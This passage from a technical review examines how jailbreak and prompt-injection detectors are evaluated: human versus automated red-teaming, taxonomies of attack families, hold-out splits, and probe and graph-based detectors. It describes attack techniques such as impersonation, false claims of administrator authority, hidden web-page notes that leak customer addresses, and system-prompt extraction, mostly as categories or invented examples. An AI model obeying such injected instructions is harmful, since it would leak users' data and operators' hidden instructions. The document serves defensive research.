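Other studies compare automated attacks with attacks by professional red-teamers. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), gave experienced red-teamers 240 harmful requests and up to 30 minutes per attempt. The defences were changes to the models themselves, with no separate detector. On the three defences also tested with automated attacks, people succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the requests. At least one of six automated methods succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%, in the same order.

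Two defences also ranked in opposite orders under automated and human attacks. CYGNET's developers reported no successful automated attacks, while automated attacks on another defence, RR, succeeded on 8.3% of requests. Human attacks succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET and 51.7% against RR. This comparison is rough because the automated results for CYGNET came from a different set-up.

Li and colleagues warn against using automated success rates in place of human ones, but their study doesn't isolate the difference between people and programs. The red-teamers could send several messages in a conversation, and up to three people could try each request, while the automated attacks had to succeed in a single message. An automated method that also used several messages might have closed some of the gap. *The Attacker Moves Second* adds that the number of attempts is a poor basis for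 comparison, since a program can make thousands of tries in the time a person needs for a few.

These red-teamers also worked from someone else's list of goals. Their results are useful for judging a defence because they show what skilled people can do in half an hour, but they don't show what attackers usually send.

### Reasons to use generated attacks

A dataset made only of observed attacks would contain few examples of rare attacks and none that nobody has tried or noticed yet. A developer worried about data theft can generate a thousand examples to add to the few observed ones. Chang and colleagues altered 40 AgentDojo cases to add properties they lacked, and some of the new attacks succeeded where the originals had failed. Li and colleagues argue that defences for critical uses should face stronger attacks than those expected in deployment. A dataset can be useful for this purpose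 because it differs from current traffic.

Fixed attacks also allow a fair comparison between defences. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate simulated control rooms, replays the same recorded messages against each agent, so any difference in the results comes from the agents or their defences, not from a new sample of attacks. According to its documentation, this doesn't estimate the damage an adaptive attacker could do. The ranking of defences can also depend on the mix of attacks, so the comparison is most useful when results are reported for each tactic.

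A public test set loses value when developers train on it. To reduce this risk, Maple and colleagues keep their exact attacks private but let authorised reviewers inspect them. Zhang and colleagues instead designed *Jailbreak Distillation* so that anyone can rerun the process with new models and attack methods. Rerunning it with the same methods would mostly produce prompts similar to the old ones, so testing on unfamiliar techniques requires adding new methods. The published procedure selects prompts by success and coverage of the original requests, but a developer could also choose them to match how often each tactic appears in observed attacks.

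Attacks generated for testing may resemble real attacks more closely if real attackers start generating theirs too. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on a contest platform run by the security company Dreadnode. Automated attempts made up only 5.2% of the total but succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual attempts. Automation may not account for the whole difference, because the people who used it may have been more skilled or may have chosen challenges that suited their programs.

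Attackers outside contests would have the same reason to automate if automation works as well for them. The résumés examined in the hireEZ study showed little sign of numerical optimisation, but fluent text from an attacking language model would be much harder to recognise than gibberish. Some of the observed attacks in existing collections may already be generated, and a developer could not reliably tell from the text alone.

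## Sorting attacks into families

To hold out a family of attacks, developers must first decide which attacks belong together. A taxonomy, or system of categories, helps them do this and see which kinds of attack a dataset lacks. It also lets them reweight recall when attackers favour different techniques from those in the test set. Overlapping categories cause few problems when developers describe a dataset, but they make it harder to split, because each attack has to be either in the training set or out of it.

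### Five ways to classify one attack

Suppose a bookshop has an AI assistant that reads reviews on the web and can look up customers' addresses. Someone hides a note in a review page, posing as the shop's system administrator and instructing the assistant to send a customer's address to an outside website. A language model wrote the note by rewording an older one from a forum.

If the developer classifies attacks by mechanism, this one belongs with other false claims of authority, including those typed into a chatbot. By goal, it belongs with all attempts to steal data, however they are worded. By delivery channel, it belongs with all injections on web pages, even a prank that asks for a poem. By generating method, it belongs with other attacks written by language models. By textual lineage, it belongs with the forum note and everything else derived from it.

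Each choice leads to a different test. Holding out a mechanism shows whether the detector can recognise a trick it wasn't trained on. Holding out a goal can reveal that the detector relies on topic words such as "address", and holding out a generating method can reveal that it relies on one model's typical phrasing. Holding out a lineage tests only whether the detector catches attacks that aren't copies or rewordings of its training data.

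If developers are worried about new tricks, mechanism is the natural way to group attacks for leave-one-family-out testing. But a mechanism usually describes how an attack affects the main model, while a detector's only input is the text. To a detector, the attacks in one family may therefore have as little in common as those in one of DARPA's categories.

### Seven families from a student challenge

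*Guarding the Guardrails* proposes a taxonomy of jailbreaks based on how they work. For the study, researchers at Sapienza University of Rome had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The nine tasks included getting the model to produce biased text, explain how to cause physical harm, and reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial prompts each. The attack succeeded in 185 of them.

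The researchers built the taxonomy from earlier classifications and refined it using what they saw in the challenge. It has seven families and 50 techniques.

| Family | What the attacker does | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or sets the request in a harmless-looking scenario | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that compete with the model's safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
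| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a distracting or complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, pleads, flatters or threatens | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Leads up to the request with false premises, bad examples or gradual steps | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special rights or says that the model has no restrictions | 100 | 11.0% |

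"Data poisoning" here means manipulating the conversation, although the term more often refers to tampering with a model's training data. Two other labels covered dialogues outside the seven families. Plain requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 dialogues, and trigger texts that other researchers had found by optimisation succeeded in 12 of 51.

The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand and could give one dialogue several labels. They assigned 2,296 labels across the seven families. If the 161 dialogues under the two further labels had no family label, the remaining 1,203 averaged 1.9 families each. The researchers did not report how often annotators agreed, so it's hard to know whether another team would have sorted the dialogues the same way.

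Among combined attacks, role-play was the most common technique, with 331 uses. Dictating how the model's answer should begin had a success rate of 31.1%. DAN prompts, which combine fiction with goal conflict, succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues. These rates partly depend on the task. One task, getting around an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%, so a technique that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was. The differences between families are also small, given that the data come from only 48 people attacking one small model.

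The dialogues are branches of conversations, so some probably share opening messages. A developer who trains on them should keep all branches of a conversation, and ideally all dialogues by the same student, on the same side of the train-test split.

The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 detect jailbreaks. They used 91 dialogues with successful jailbreaks and left out tasks such as revealing the hidden word, where they considered malicious intent subjective. GPT-5 flagged 65.9% of the dialogues without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it, gaining 13 detections and losing 2. If the taxonomy made no difference and the dialogues were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

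But the test included no benign dialogues, so GPT-5 may simply have become more likely to flag any dialogue. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same challenge, which is a form of leakage, so the gain could be smaller on attacks that didn't influence the categories.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Its average recall at the family level was 0.22 without the taxonomy and 0.26 with it. The task was to name only techniques likely to succeed in the model's next reply, which is harder than ordinary labelling. Even so, developers who want a language model to sort their attacks should check a sample of its labels by hand.

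### Public lists of risks and techniques

Security organisations publish classifications that many companies already use. OWASP (2026), an open security community, released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the other categories include supply chain risks and misinformation. The list covers risks to an application, so it is of little use for sorting prompts. Nearly every attack in a jailbreak or injection dataset would fall under prompt injection, because OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of it.

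The types within that category are more useful. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. It also describes an unintentional injection: a company puts an instruction in a job advert to catch AI-written applications, and an applicant's language model follows it. The company isn't attacking the applicant, so this case is hard to classify by goal but easy by channel.

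MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also classifies injections by how they reach the model, as direct, indirect or triggered. A user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off a triggered injection, and the text may already have been in that environment, hidden from the user. The same text on a web page could therefore be both indirect and triggered. A developer would need a rule for such cases before using the three types as groups.

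The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* reports that the taxonomy has two types of prompt injection, direct and indirect. The table compares the levels of each scheme that a developer could use for a split. *Guarding the Guardrails* appears twice because its families contain 31 techniques at the next level down, some of which have their own subdivisions.

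| Scheme | Usable level | Groups | What a held-out group tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Types of prompt injection | 2 | A new channel |
| MITRE ATLAS | Types of prompt injection | 3 | A new channel |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Types of prompt injection | 2 | A new channel |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Families | 7 | A new mechanism |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Techniques | 31 | A new variant of a known mechanism |

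More groups give a more precise average. If recall varied between groups with a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the earlier invented example, the standard error would be about 0.11 with seven families and 0.05 with 31 techniques. The second figure is too low because techniques in the same family are related.

Some schemes divide attacks even more finely. The *Jailbreak Taxonomy* from 0din, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, sorts jailbreaks into categories, strategies and techniques. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* covers more than 220 named techniques. Many of these techniques would have few or no examples in a typical dataset, so they would be more useful for checking the dataset's coverage than for splitting it.

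None of these lists shows how often each attack occurs. OWASP's ranking is especially easy to misread as a measure of frequency. OWASP analysed a set of real incidents for the first time for the 2026 edition, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the list is still based mainly on a community vote, and that the vote and the incident data sometimes differed.

### From labels to a split

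Suppose the bookshop's assistant must also keep the endings of novels secret, and the developer has collected six attacks. All six are invented.

| Attack | Description | Mechanism | Channel | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A customer asks the assistant to play a librarian who tells a colleague the ending | Impersonation | Chat | 1 |
| B | A program copies A and replaces the librarian with a bus driver | Impersonation | Chat | 1 |
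| C | A hidden note, supposedly from the administrator, asks for a customer's address | Privilege escalation | Web page | 2 |
| D | Someone translates C into Welsh and emails it | Privilege escalation and obfuscation | Email | 2 |
| E | A customer writes a new role-play scene and puts full stops between the letters of the request | Impersonation and obfuscation | Chat | 3 |
| F | A customer starts with questions about the plot and moves gradually towards the ending | Data poisoning | Chat | 4 |

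The developer first labels every attack by mechanism and channel. With both labels, the developer can hold out privilege escalation and check whether any failures come from the claim of authority or from the unfamiliar format of web pages and emails. Recording each attack's goal and how it was generated also helps, in case the detector relies on one of them.

Labels should describe the final text, because a program that applies two techniques may produce a prompt that contains only one. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple rewriting methods to 520 harmful requests. They checked whether both changes were still present in the final text, and found that some pairs were structurally incompatible. If a program adds a role-play scene and then removes it by paraphrasing, the result isn't a role-play attack, even though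 the program's log lists it as one.

Next, the developer merges near-duplicates and attacks built from the same template into lineage groups, and keeps each group on one side of the split. A and B form one group, and C and D form another. One of C and D is a Welsh translation of the other, so they share almost no words, and the developer needs a record of where each attack came from to match them.

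The developer then needs a rule for attacks with more than one mechanism. A cautious rule is to remove from training every attack that uses the held-out mechanism, along with the rest of its lineage group. If the held-out mechanism is impersonation, this rule removes A, B and E. The developer tests on all three but reports E separately, because the detector might recognise it from the disguised spelling.

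Before labelling the full dataset, two annotators should label the same sample independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when a family is rare, so the developer can use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 200 attacks uses impersonation, and they agree on 170 (85%). If each annotator says yes to half the attacks, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each says yes to only 10%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. In the second case, only five attacks get a yes from both annotators, and each annotator says yes to 15 that the other rejects. The developer should calculate kappa for each family and rewrite the definitions of families with low kappa.

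Poor labels can make a held-out test too easy. If annotators miss 50 of 1,000 role-play attacks, those 50 stay in the training set when the developer holds out role-play. The detector might learn to recognise role-play from them, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the detector can recognise it without having seen any.

The developer should decide on the attack families before training any detector. Otherwise, they would be tempted to change the families after seeing a low score. For example, merging a hard family with two easy ones could hide the detector's failure on the hard family in an average.

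Finally, the developer gives the grouping a version number and publishes it with the results, because small revisions can change conclusions. The *Guarding the Guardrails* paper reports 1,364 dialogues, and persuasion has the third-highest success rate of its seven families, at 14.4%. The project's website reports 1,398 dialogues, and persuasion ranks first, at 17.1%. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten of OWASP's categories but reordered eight of them, so a label that records only a category's number is ambiguous without the year.

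### Attacks that belong to several families

Combined attacks are the main difficulty for any split by mechanism. Merging all attacks that share a label would keep each mechanism on one side of the split, but it can put nearly all the attacks in one group. In the bookshop's collection, E links impersonation to obfuscation and D links obfuscation to privilege escalation, so A to E would form one group and only F would remain. The students' attacks average nearly two families per dialogue, so they would probably merge almost completely.

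Giving each attack only its main label avoids this but causes leakage. If E counts as obfuscation, it stays in the training data when the developer holds out impersonation, so the detector learns about role-play from it. Treating every combination as a separate family is impractical, because seven families can form 120 combinations of two or more.

Removing every attack that uses the held-out mechanism prevents this leakage but can leave too little training data. In the students' dataset, holding out impersonation would remove 696 dialogues, or 51%, while holding out obfuscation would remove about 10%. A lower score for impersonation might then be due to the smaller training set. To make the comparison fair, the developer could train every run on the same number of dialogues, at most 668.

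The rule also can't make up for missing examples. When the bookshop's developer holds out obfuscation, D and E leave the training set, and so does C because it shares a lineage with D. That leaves A, B and F for training. The detector might then catch E by recognising the role-play it learned from A, which wouldn't show whether it can read disguised spelling. To test that, the developer needs some attacks that use obfuscation alone.

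Bugnot and colleagues found that most pairs of attack techniques they tested worked no better than the stronger technique alone, although a few worked better. They measured success against language models, so their results don't show which combinations are hard to detect. An extra technique may give the detector another clue, or it may hide the clue the detector relies on. Developers should therefore report recall on combined attacks separately.

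### Conventional boundaries, new families and cost

One objection is that the boundaries between families are conventions, so the results depend on arbitrary choices. *Guarding the Guardrails* classifies asking the model to play an expert as impersonation, citing an expert as persuasion, and claiming to be an administrator as privilege escalation. Another team could reasonably put all three in one family based on authority.

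Moving a single technique to another family can also change a family's results. Students used short trigger phrases on their own in 41 dialogues and succeeded in 12. The taxonomy puts such phrases under encoding and obfuscation, which had 13 successes in total. If that total includes the 12, the family's other 98 dialogues had one success, and moving the trigger phrases would cut its success rate from 9.4% to about 1%. The researchers may instead have counted some of these dialogues with the ready-made triggers, which also had 12 successes.

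This objection is a good reason to distrust fine-grained comparisons between families, but a held-out test is still meaningful. If a detector misses most of a clearly described group of attacks, that failure is real whatever the group is called. A developer can also repeat the test with a second reasonable grouping, such as one that merges the three kinds of authority, and report both results. If the two differ greatly, readers should rely on the results for each technique rather than the average.

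A taxonomy also can't include a family that nobody has seen. Developers can add an "other" label and track how often annotators use it. If the label becomes common, they should look for a mechanism that those attacks share and define a new family in the next version. Before adding the attacks to the training set, they should test the existing detector on them. This test gives better evidence of how the detector handles new families than holding out an old family does, because the developers couldn't have designed the detector with those attacks in mind.

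Developers can save money by labelling attack strategies rather than every prompt made from them. Hossain and colleagues made 114,000 prompts from 912 strategies. If two annotators each spent two minutes per item, labelling would take 7,600 hours for the prompts but about 61 for the strategies. The developer would still need to check a sample of the finished prompts, since rewriting may remove the strategy. The saving is smaller for observed attacks, because their templates aren't known in advance.

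### Expert families and clusters

Clustering software is a cheaper way to form groups. It converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its wording or meaning, then groups attacks whose numbers are close. It can process a large dataset quickly and find groups that experts didn't think to look for. But the number of groups depends heavily on the method and settings. This applies to both the 5,688 clusters of tactics from the chat logs and the 363 templates from the web search.

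Clusters also may not correspond to mechanisms. In the bookshop's collection, a program that compares meaning might put A, B, E and F together because they all ask for the ending of a novel. A program that compares wording would group A with B but would probably separate C from D. Holding out these clusters would test the detector on a new topic or new wording, but the same tricks could still appear in the training data. Expert annotators can group attacks that look completely different, but only if they recognise the mechanism and apply the definitions consistently.

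The two methods work well together. Clustering can find most near-duplicates and attacks built from the same template, while experts decide which mechanisms to hold out. Experts can also inspect clusters that contain several mechanisms, since these may be due to labelling errors or a shared template.

It's unclear whether expert families or clusters better predict a detector's recall on new attacks. A developer who knows when each attack was recorded could test this by grouping the older attacks both ways and, for each grouping, averaging the recall on groups held out of training. The developer would then train a detector on all the older attacks and measure its recall on later attacks from new lineages. The grouping whose average was closer to that recall would be the better guide for that developer's traffic, although a single comparison could easily favour the wrong one by chance.

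## Experiments that hold out whole datasets or families

Few public collections record when attackers used each prompt, so researchers can rarely train a detector on older attacks and test it on later ones. Instead, most researchers remove a dataset or an attack family from the training data and test whether the detector still recognises the attacks in it. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, ran one of the most detailed experiments of this kind.

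### Held-out datasets against random splits

Fomin's detectors are linear probes, which are simple classifiers that label a prompt using a language model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers the model produces as it processes the prompt. Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 samples, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and attempts to extract a password. The benign samples are mostly emails and ordinary instructions.

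On Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which divides the samples at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs of attack and benign samples that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models, and the drop in AUC across all four ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

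The drop may be slightly underestimated for the three other models, because Fomin used accuracy on the held-out datasets to choose which layer of each model to read. The 95% interval for the AUC of 0.912 (0.911 to 0.915) is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if every sample were independent. Results differ far more between datasets than it suggests.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could measure accuracy on each test set with the rest of that dataset either in or out of the training data. For SafeGuard, a mixed collection of attacks and benign prompts, accuracy was 97.9% with the dataset in training and 96.7% without it. For Jayavibhav, another mixed collection, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. For Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attempts, it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so the gaps are approximate.

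Results for a single dataset can also depend heavily on the model and the probe. InjecAgent is a benchmark of injections hidden in tool outputs. When InjecAgent was held out, the probe caught 98.9% of its 1,054 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Llama-3.3-70B, two probes that read the same layer in different forms caught 28.7% and 100%. InjecAgent's prompts share a format, so a probe may flag nearly all of them or almost none, in which case the 1,054 attacks are not much more informative than a handful.

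### How much pooling contributes

Part of the gap may come from computing a single AUC on the pooled scores of all the held-out runs. Each run has its own probe, and the probes may score on different scales. For example, one probe might give an attack 0.3 and a benign prompt 0.1, while another gives an attack 0.9 and a benign prompt 0.5. Both probes rank their own samples perfectly, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the attack at 0.3 scores below the benign prompt at 0.5. Random folds mostly avoid this problem because their probes train on nearly the same mix of data.

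Mismatched scales can't explain all of the results. Six datasets contain both attacks and benign samples, so each has an AUC that comes from a single probe and isn't affected by pooling. These AUCs range from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA. Even the best possible threshold would have raised the F1 for Jayavibhav by less than one point.

Pooling probably contributes something. On Deepset, which has 546 prompts, the best threshold was 0.01, and the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 8 points compared with that threshold. BIPIA's best threshold was also 0.01, but that is weaker evidence of a mismatch because about 95% of its samples are attacks. A detector that flags everything on BIPIA gets an F1 of about 0.98.

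Fomin also tested a version of the probe that reads a different encoding of the activations. Its AUC averaged 0.867 within the six mixed datasets and was 0.838 when pooled over all the datasets. The two figures cover different data and use slightly different settings, so the difference of about three points is only weak evidence of the size of the pooling effect. Comparing AUC within each mixed dataset under both kinds of split would measure the effect better.

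A company that runs one detector will usually have one threshold, and text from a new source can push all of the detector's scores up or down. The pooled AUC may therefore be a reasonable warning about performance in use, even if some of the drop comes from the 17 probes having different scales, a problem a single detector wouldn't have.

### Shortcuts and attempted remedies

Fomin's classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out which features depended on particular datasets. A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play.

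The detector gives each feature a weight. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with every dataset in training, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after Fomin removes dataset $i$, then the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature with retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 highest-weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. Six of Llama's 14 were much more common in attacks than in benign prompts, so they looked like good evidence of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav dataset.

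The count depends on the cutoff. On Llama it would be 7 features at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Six of the 14 features depended on Mosscap, which supplied nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the training data, so even a feature that truly recognised such attacks would lose most of its weight without Mosscap.

Deleting all 14 features barely changed the average AUC, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin then tried seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

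| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weight samples in inverse proportion to dataset size | −1.0 points |
| Weight samples by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 points |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 points |
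| Balance attacks and benign samples within each dataset | 0.0 points |
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

These changes are in accuracy and the 8.4-point gap on Llama is in AUC, so they aren't directly comparable. But the best remedy raised Llama's held-out accuracy of 81.8% by less than half a point. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively. The balancing test also had little chance of helping, since the original probe already gave attacks and benign samples equal weight.

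Removing information about the dataset had the largest effect, and it made the detector worse. Removing 16 random directions from the activations barely changed overall accuracy, but removing the 16 that best identified the dataset raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Fomin concludes that the signals for source and attack partly overlap. The overlap is unsurprising because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label, so anything that identifies one of those datasets also predicts the label.

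Fomin checked whether single-label datasets caused the gap by looking at five mixed-label datasets, and still found an average gap of 12.5 points. The problem therefore isn't confined to single-label test sets. Single-label datasets may still contribute to it, because they remained in the training data.

### One dataset or the whole category

Holding out one dataset can leave very similar attacks in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, the probe still trained on HarmBench, a similar list. Fomin therefore ran another experiment that removed all the datasets in a category together.

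| Category | Datasets held out | Accuracy with one dataset out | Accuracy with the category out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail-Inject | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign text | Five collections | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with single datasets held out, and pooled AUC was 2.8 points lower. The change that matters most was on harmful requests, since the probe had caught most of them with single datasets held out but now missed most of them. The two lists hold only 920 of the 105,000 samples, so a shortage of training data is not a plausible explanation.

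Fomin attributes the drop to the similarity of the two lists, whose activations are unusually close together. Narendra (2026) provides independent evidence in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, a study of another probe-based detector. Narendra compared each attack collection with all the others and found close paraphrases for about 15% of AdvBench and 10% of HarmBench, or about 13% of the two lists combined. Even if Fomin's probe caught all of these prompts only because it had trained on their paraphrases, that would explain only about half of the 26.5-point drop. Looser similarities in topic and phrasing probably explain some of the rest.

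Removing harmful requests from the training data also changes what "attack" means. Most of the remaining attacks involve a trick or an injected instruction. A plain harmful request involves neither, so a probe that has learned to recognise tricks is unlikely to flag it. The 44.6% accuracy is therefore a serious problem for a company that wants to use the probe to block harmful requests, but less serious for one that uses a separate moderation system for them.

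The stable result for jailbreaks doesn't show how the probe would handle them if it had never trained on any. Holding out the jailbreak category removed only WildJailbreak and Yanismiraoui. Fomin put Jayavibhav and Qualifire, two mixed datasets that also contain jailbreaks, in a separate category, so their jailbreaks stayed in training. The probe had therefore probably seen techniques similar to those in the test.

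For indirect injections, accuracy changed in opposite directions across the datasets. It rose by 9.9 points on LLMail-Inject when the other two datasets were also held out, but the category average fell by 0.7 points, so accuracy on BIPIA and InjecAgent must have fallen by about 6 or 7 points on average. The three datasets also differ in format: LLMail-Inject consists of emails, InjecAgent of tool outputs, and BIPIA of a mix that includes emails, code and tables. Each may have been unfamiliar enough on its own that removing the others made little further difference. Accuracy was about 62% in both tests, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the probe recognises injections wherever they appear.

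With all five benign collections held out, the false-positive rate rose from 5.8% to 9.5%. That is a large increase, though the same change looks small when expressed as accuracy on benign text. The probe could learn what ordinary text looks like only from the benign samples in mixed datasets.

Fomin prefers holding out datasets because results vary more within categories than between them. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, and 98.9% of InjecAgent but only about 63% of BIPIA. The average detection rates for the attack categories differed by less than 9 points. Fomin thinks that formatting and style affect detection considerably, in addition to the attack method, and that a single score for each category would hide this.

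This argument is a good reason to report every dataset separately. It is weaker evidence that dataset hold-out is the better test of new attacks, because averages of several datasets usually vary less than the individual datasets, even with random assignment to categories. The categories are also broad. For example, HarmBench includes requests that come with a supporting text and AdvBench does not, so some of the 48-point difference between them may reflect the type of request rather than its source.

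The argument for holding out families depends on the results for harmful requests. A developer who ran only the dataset test would expect to catch about 71% of harmful requests. That estimate is fair for a new list of the same kind, but far too high for a category entirely missing from the training data, as happens when attackers invent a new kind of attack.

A practical approach is to hold out each dataset in turn, then hold out the whole family wherever two datasets closely resemble each other. The extra runs take only minutes each with a simple probe. The developer also has to search the mixed datasets for members of the held-out family, or the test may repeat the problem with Fomin's jailbreaks.

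### Near-perfect recall on held-out families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data, with no false positives. AdvGuard protects the system prompt, which contains an operator's hidden instructions to a model, by looking for users who try to reconstruct those instructions through a long series of questions.

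AdvGuard checks each question individually, then adds it to a graph of the session. It links the question to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request therefore builds a large connected group, while unrelated questions stay separate. Once a group contains 30 questions, AdvGuard adds up the similarity of its links and runs a statistical test for unusually high totals. A neural network then uses the pattern of links in suspicious groups to classify whether they are attacks.

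The hold-out experiment trained the network on graphs from three attack families and tested it on the fourth. Recall was 100% on three of the held-out families and 99.90% on PLeak, which uses a program to search for questions that make a model reveal its instructions. Each test used about 2,000 graphs, half from attacks and half from benign activity.

The benign data made this test easier. Nayan and colleagues divided one pool of benign prompts into training, validation and test sets, so the test included no benign text from a new source. When they instead mixed attacks from all four families into real conversations from WildChat, the false-positive rate was 3.40%. With another set of conversations, OASST1, it was 0.10%. AdvGuard's zero false alarms in one pool therefore don't reliably predict how many it would raise elsewhere.

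Although the attack families use different wording, their graphs also tend to look alike. The network receives only the strengths and arrangement of the links, and each attack method produces many related attempts at a similar goal. The new user-to-root attacks in the DARPA evaluation were easy to detect for much the same reason, since many of them left familiar traces.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that repetition accounts for most of the detector's performance. With the neural network switched off, the statistical test on total similarity still had a recall of about 100% on three sets of conversations, with false-positive rates from 0% to 6.7%. Nayan and colleagues argue that the pattern of links is essential, because a classifier without it was right only 40.5% of the time on average. But guessing would be right 50% of the time on balanced data, so the low score may reflect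 a weak classifier or an unbalanced test more than the value of the links.

The result may still reflect real generalisation. If every attempt to extract a system prompt needs dozens of similar questions, a detector that detects repetition should also work on new methods. The weakness is that all four held-out families behave in the way the detector was designed to detect. An attacker who used several accounts, or made each question very different from the last, would be a harder test. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge both strategies but argue that they would make extraction less efficient.

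An attacker could also stop before the thirtieth question, leaving only the check on individual prompts. That check caught at least 95% of attacks in one set of tests but 69% in another. AdvGuard's recall was also lower, between 91.14% and 100%, when Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into streams of ordinary prompts. It's odd for a detector to do better on unseen families than in its main tests. The most likely reason is that the graphs in the hold-out experiment were easier to classify.

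Nayan and colleagues tested two attack programs that adapt to the model's replies, including refusals from AdvGuard. Without a defence, these programs recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the program and the model. With AdvGuard, they recovered it in at most 1%. These results are better evidence that AdvGuard is useful than the hold-out score is.

### Holding out attacks and benign text together

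Narendra's experiment avoids the shared benign pool by holding out one attack source and one benign source together in each test. The detector is a linear probe on the activations of a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. The direct-attack tests used six attack sources and four benign sources, making 24 combinations. The indirect-injection tests used four attack sources and the same four benign sources, making 16.

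Narendra also checked the sources for leakage before testing, by measuring the share of samples in a source that had 13 consecutive words in common with another source of the same class. This finds copied passages but can miss paraphrases, so Narendra also converted every sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and found its nearest neighbour in the other sources. A similarity of 0.85 or more, out of a maximum of 1, counted as a strong paraphrase.

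A source could enter the experiment only if each measure flagged no more than 5% of its samples. AdvBench and HarmBench had too many paraphrases to qualify, although AdvBench had few copied passages. This explains how Fomin could find no exact copies of attacks across datasets, even though the datasets closely resembled each other. However, neither measure would link two attacks that use the same trick with completely different requests.

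Across the four guard models, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of benign samples passed) was between 0.77 and 0.84 for direct attacks and between 0.91 and 0.92 for indirect injections. On average, it beat the guard models' own verdicts by 16.4 percentage points. It was also more than three times as fast, because it didn't have to wait for the model to write an answer.

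Choosing which layer the probe reads may have caused slight leakage. Narendra used one layer for all the tests with a given guard model and type of attack, and chose it by averaging results from within every training set. A source held out in one test is in the training data for others, so every source had some influence on the choice. Choosing one layer from a limited set probably doesn't raise the scores much.

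Indirect injections were surprisingly the easier task, given that they had the lowest accuracy of any category when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. Narendra suggests that they show up more clearly in the activations than in the guard model's verdict. The choice of benign text may be a simpler explanation. Three of the four benign sources are collections of user prompts and the fourth is the Enron email archive, so none contains ordinary tool outputs. A probe could therefore do well by treating any tool output as suspicious. Holding out one benign source wouldn't expose this, since the others have no tool output either.

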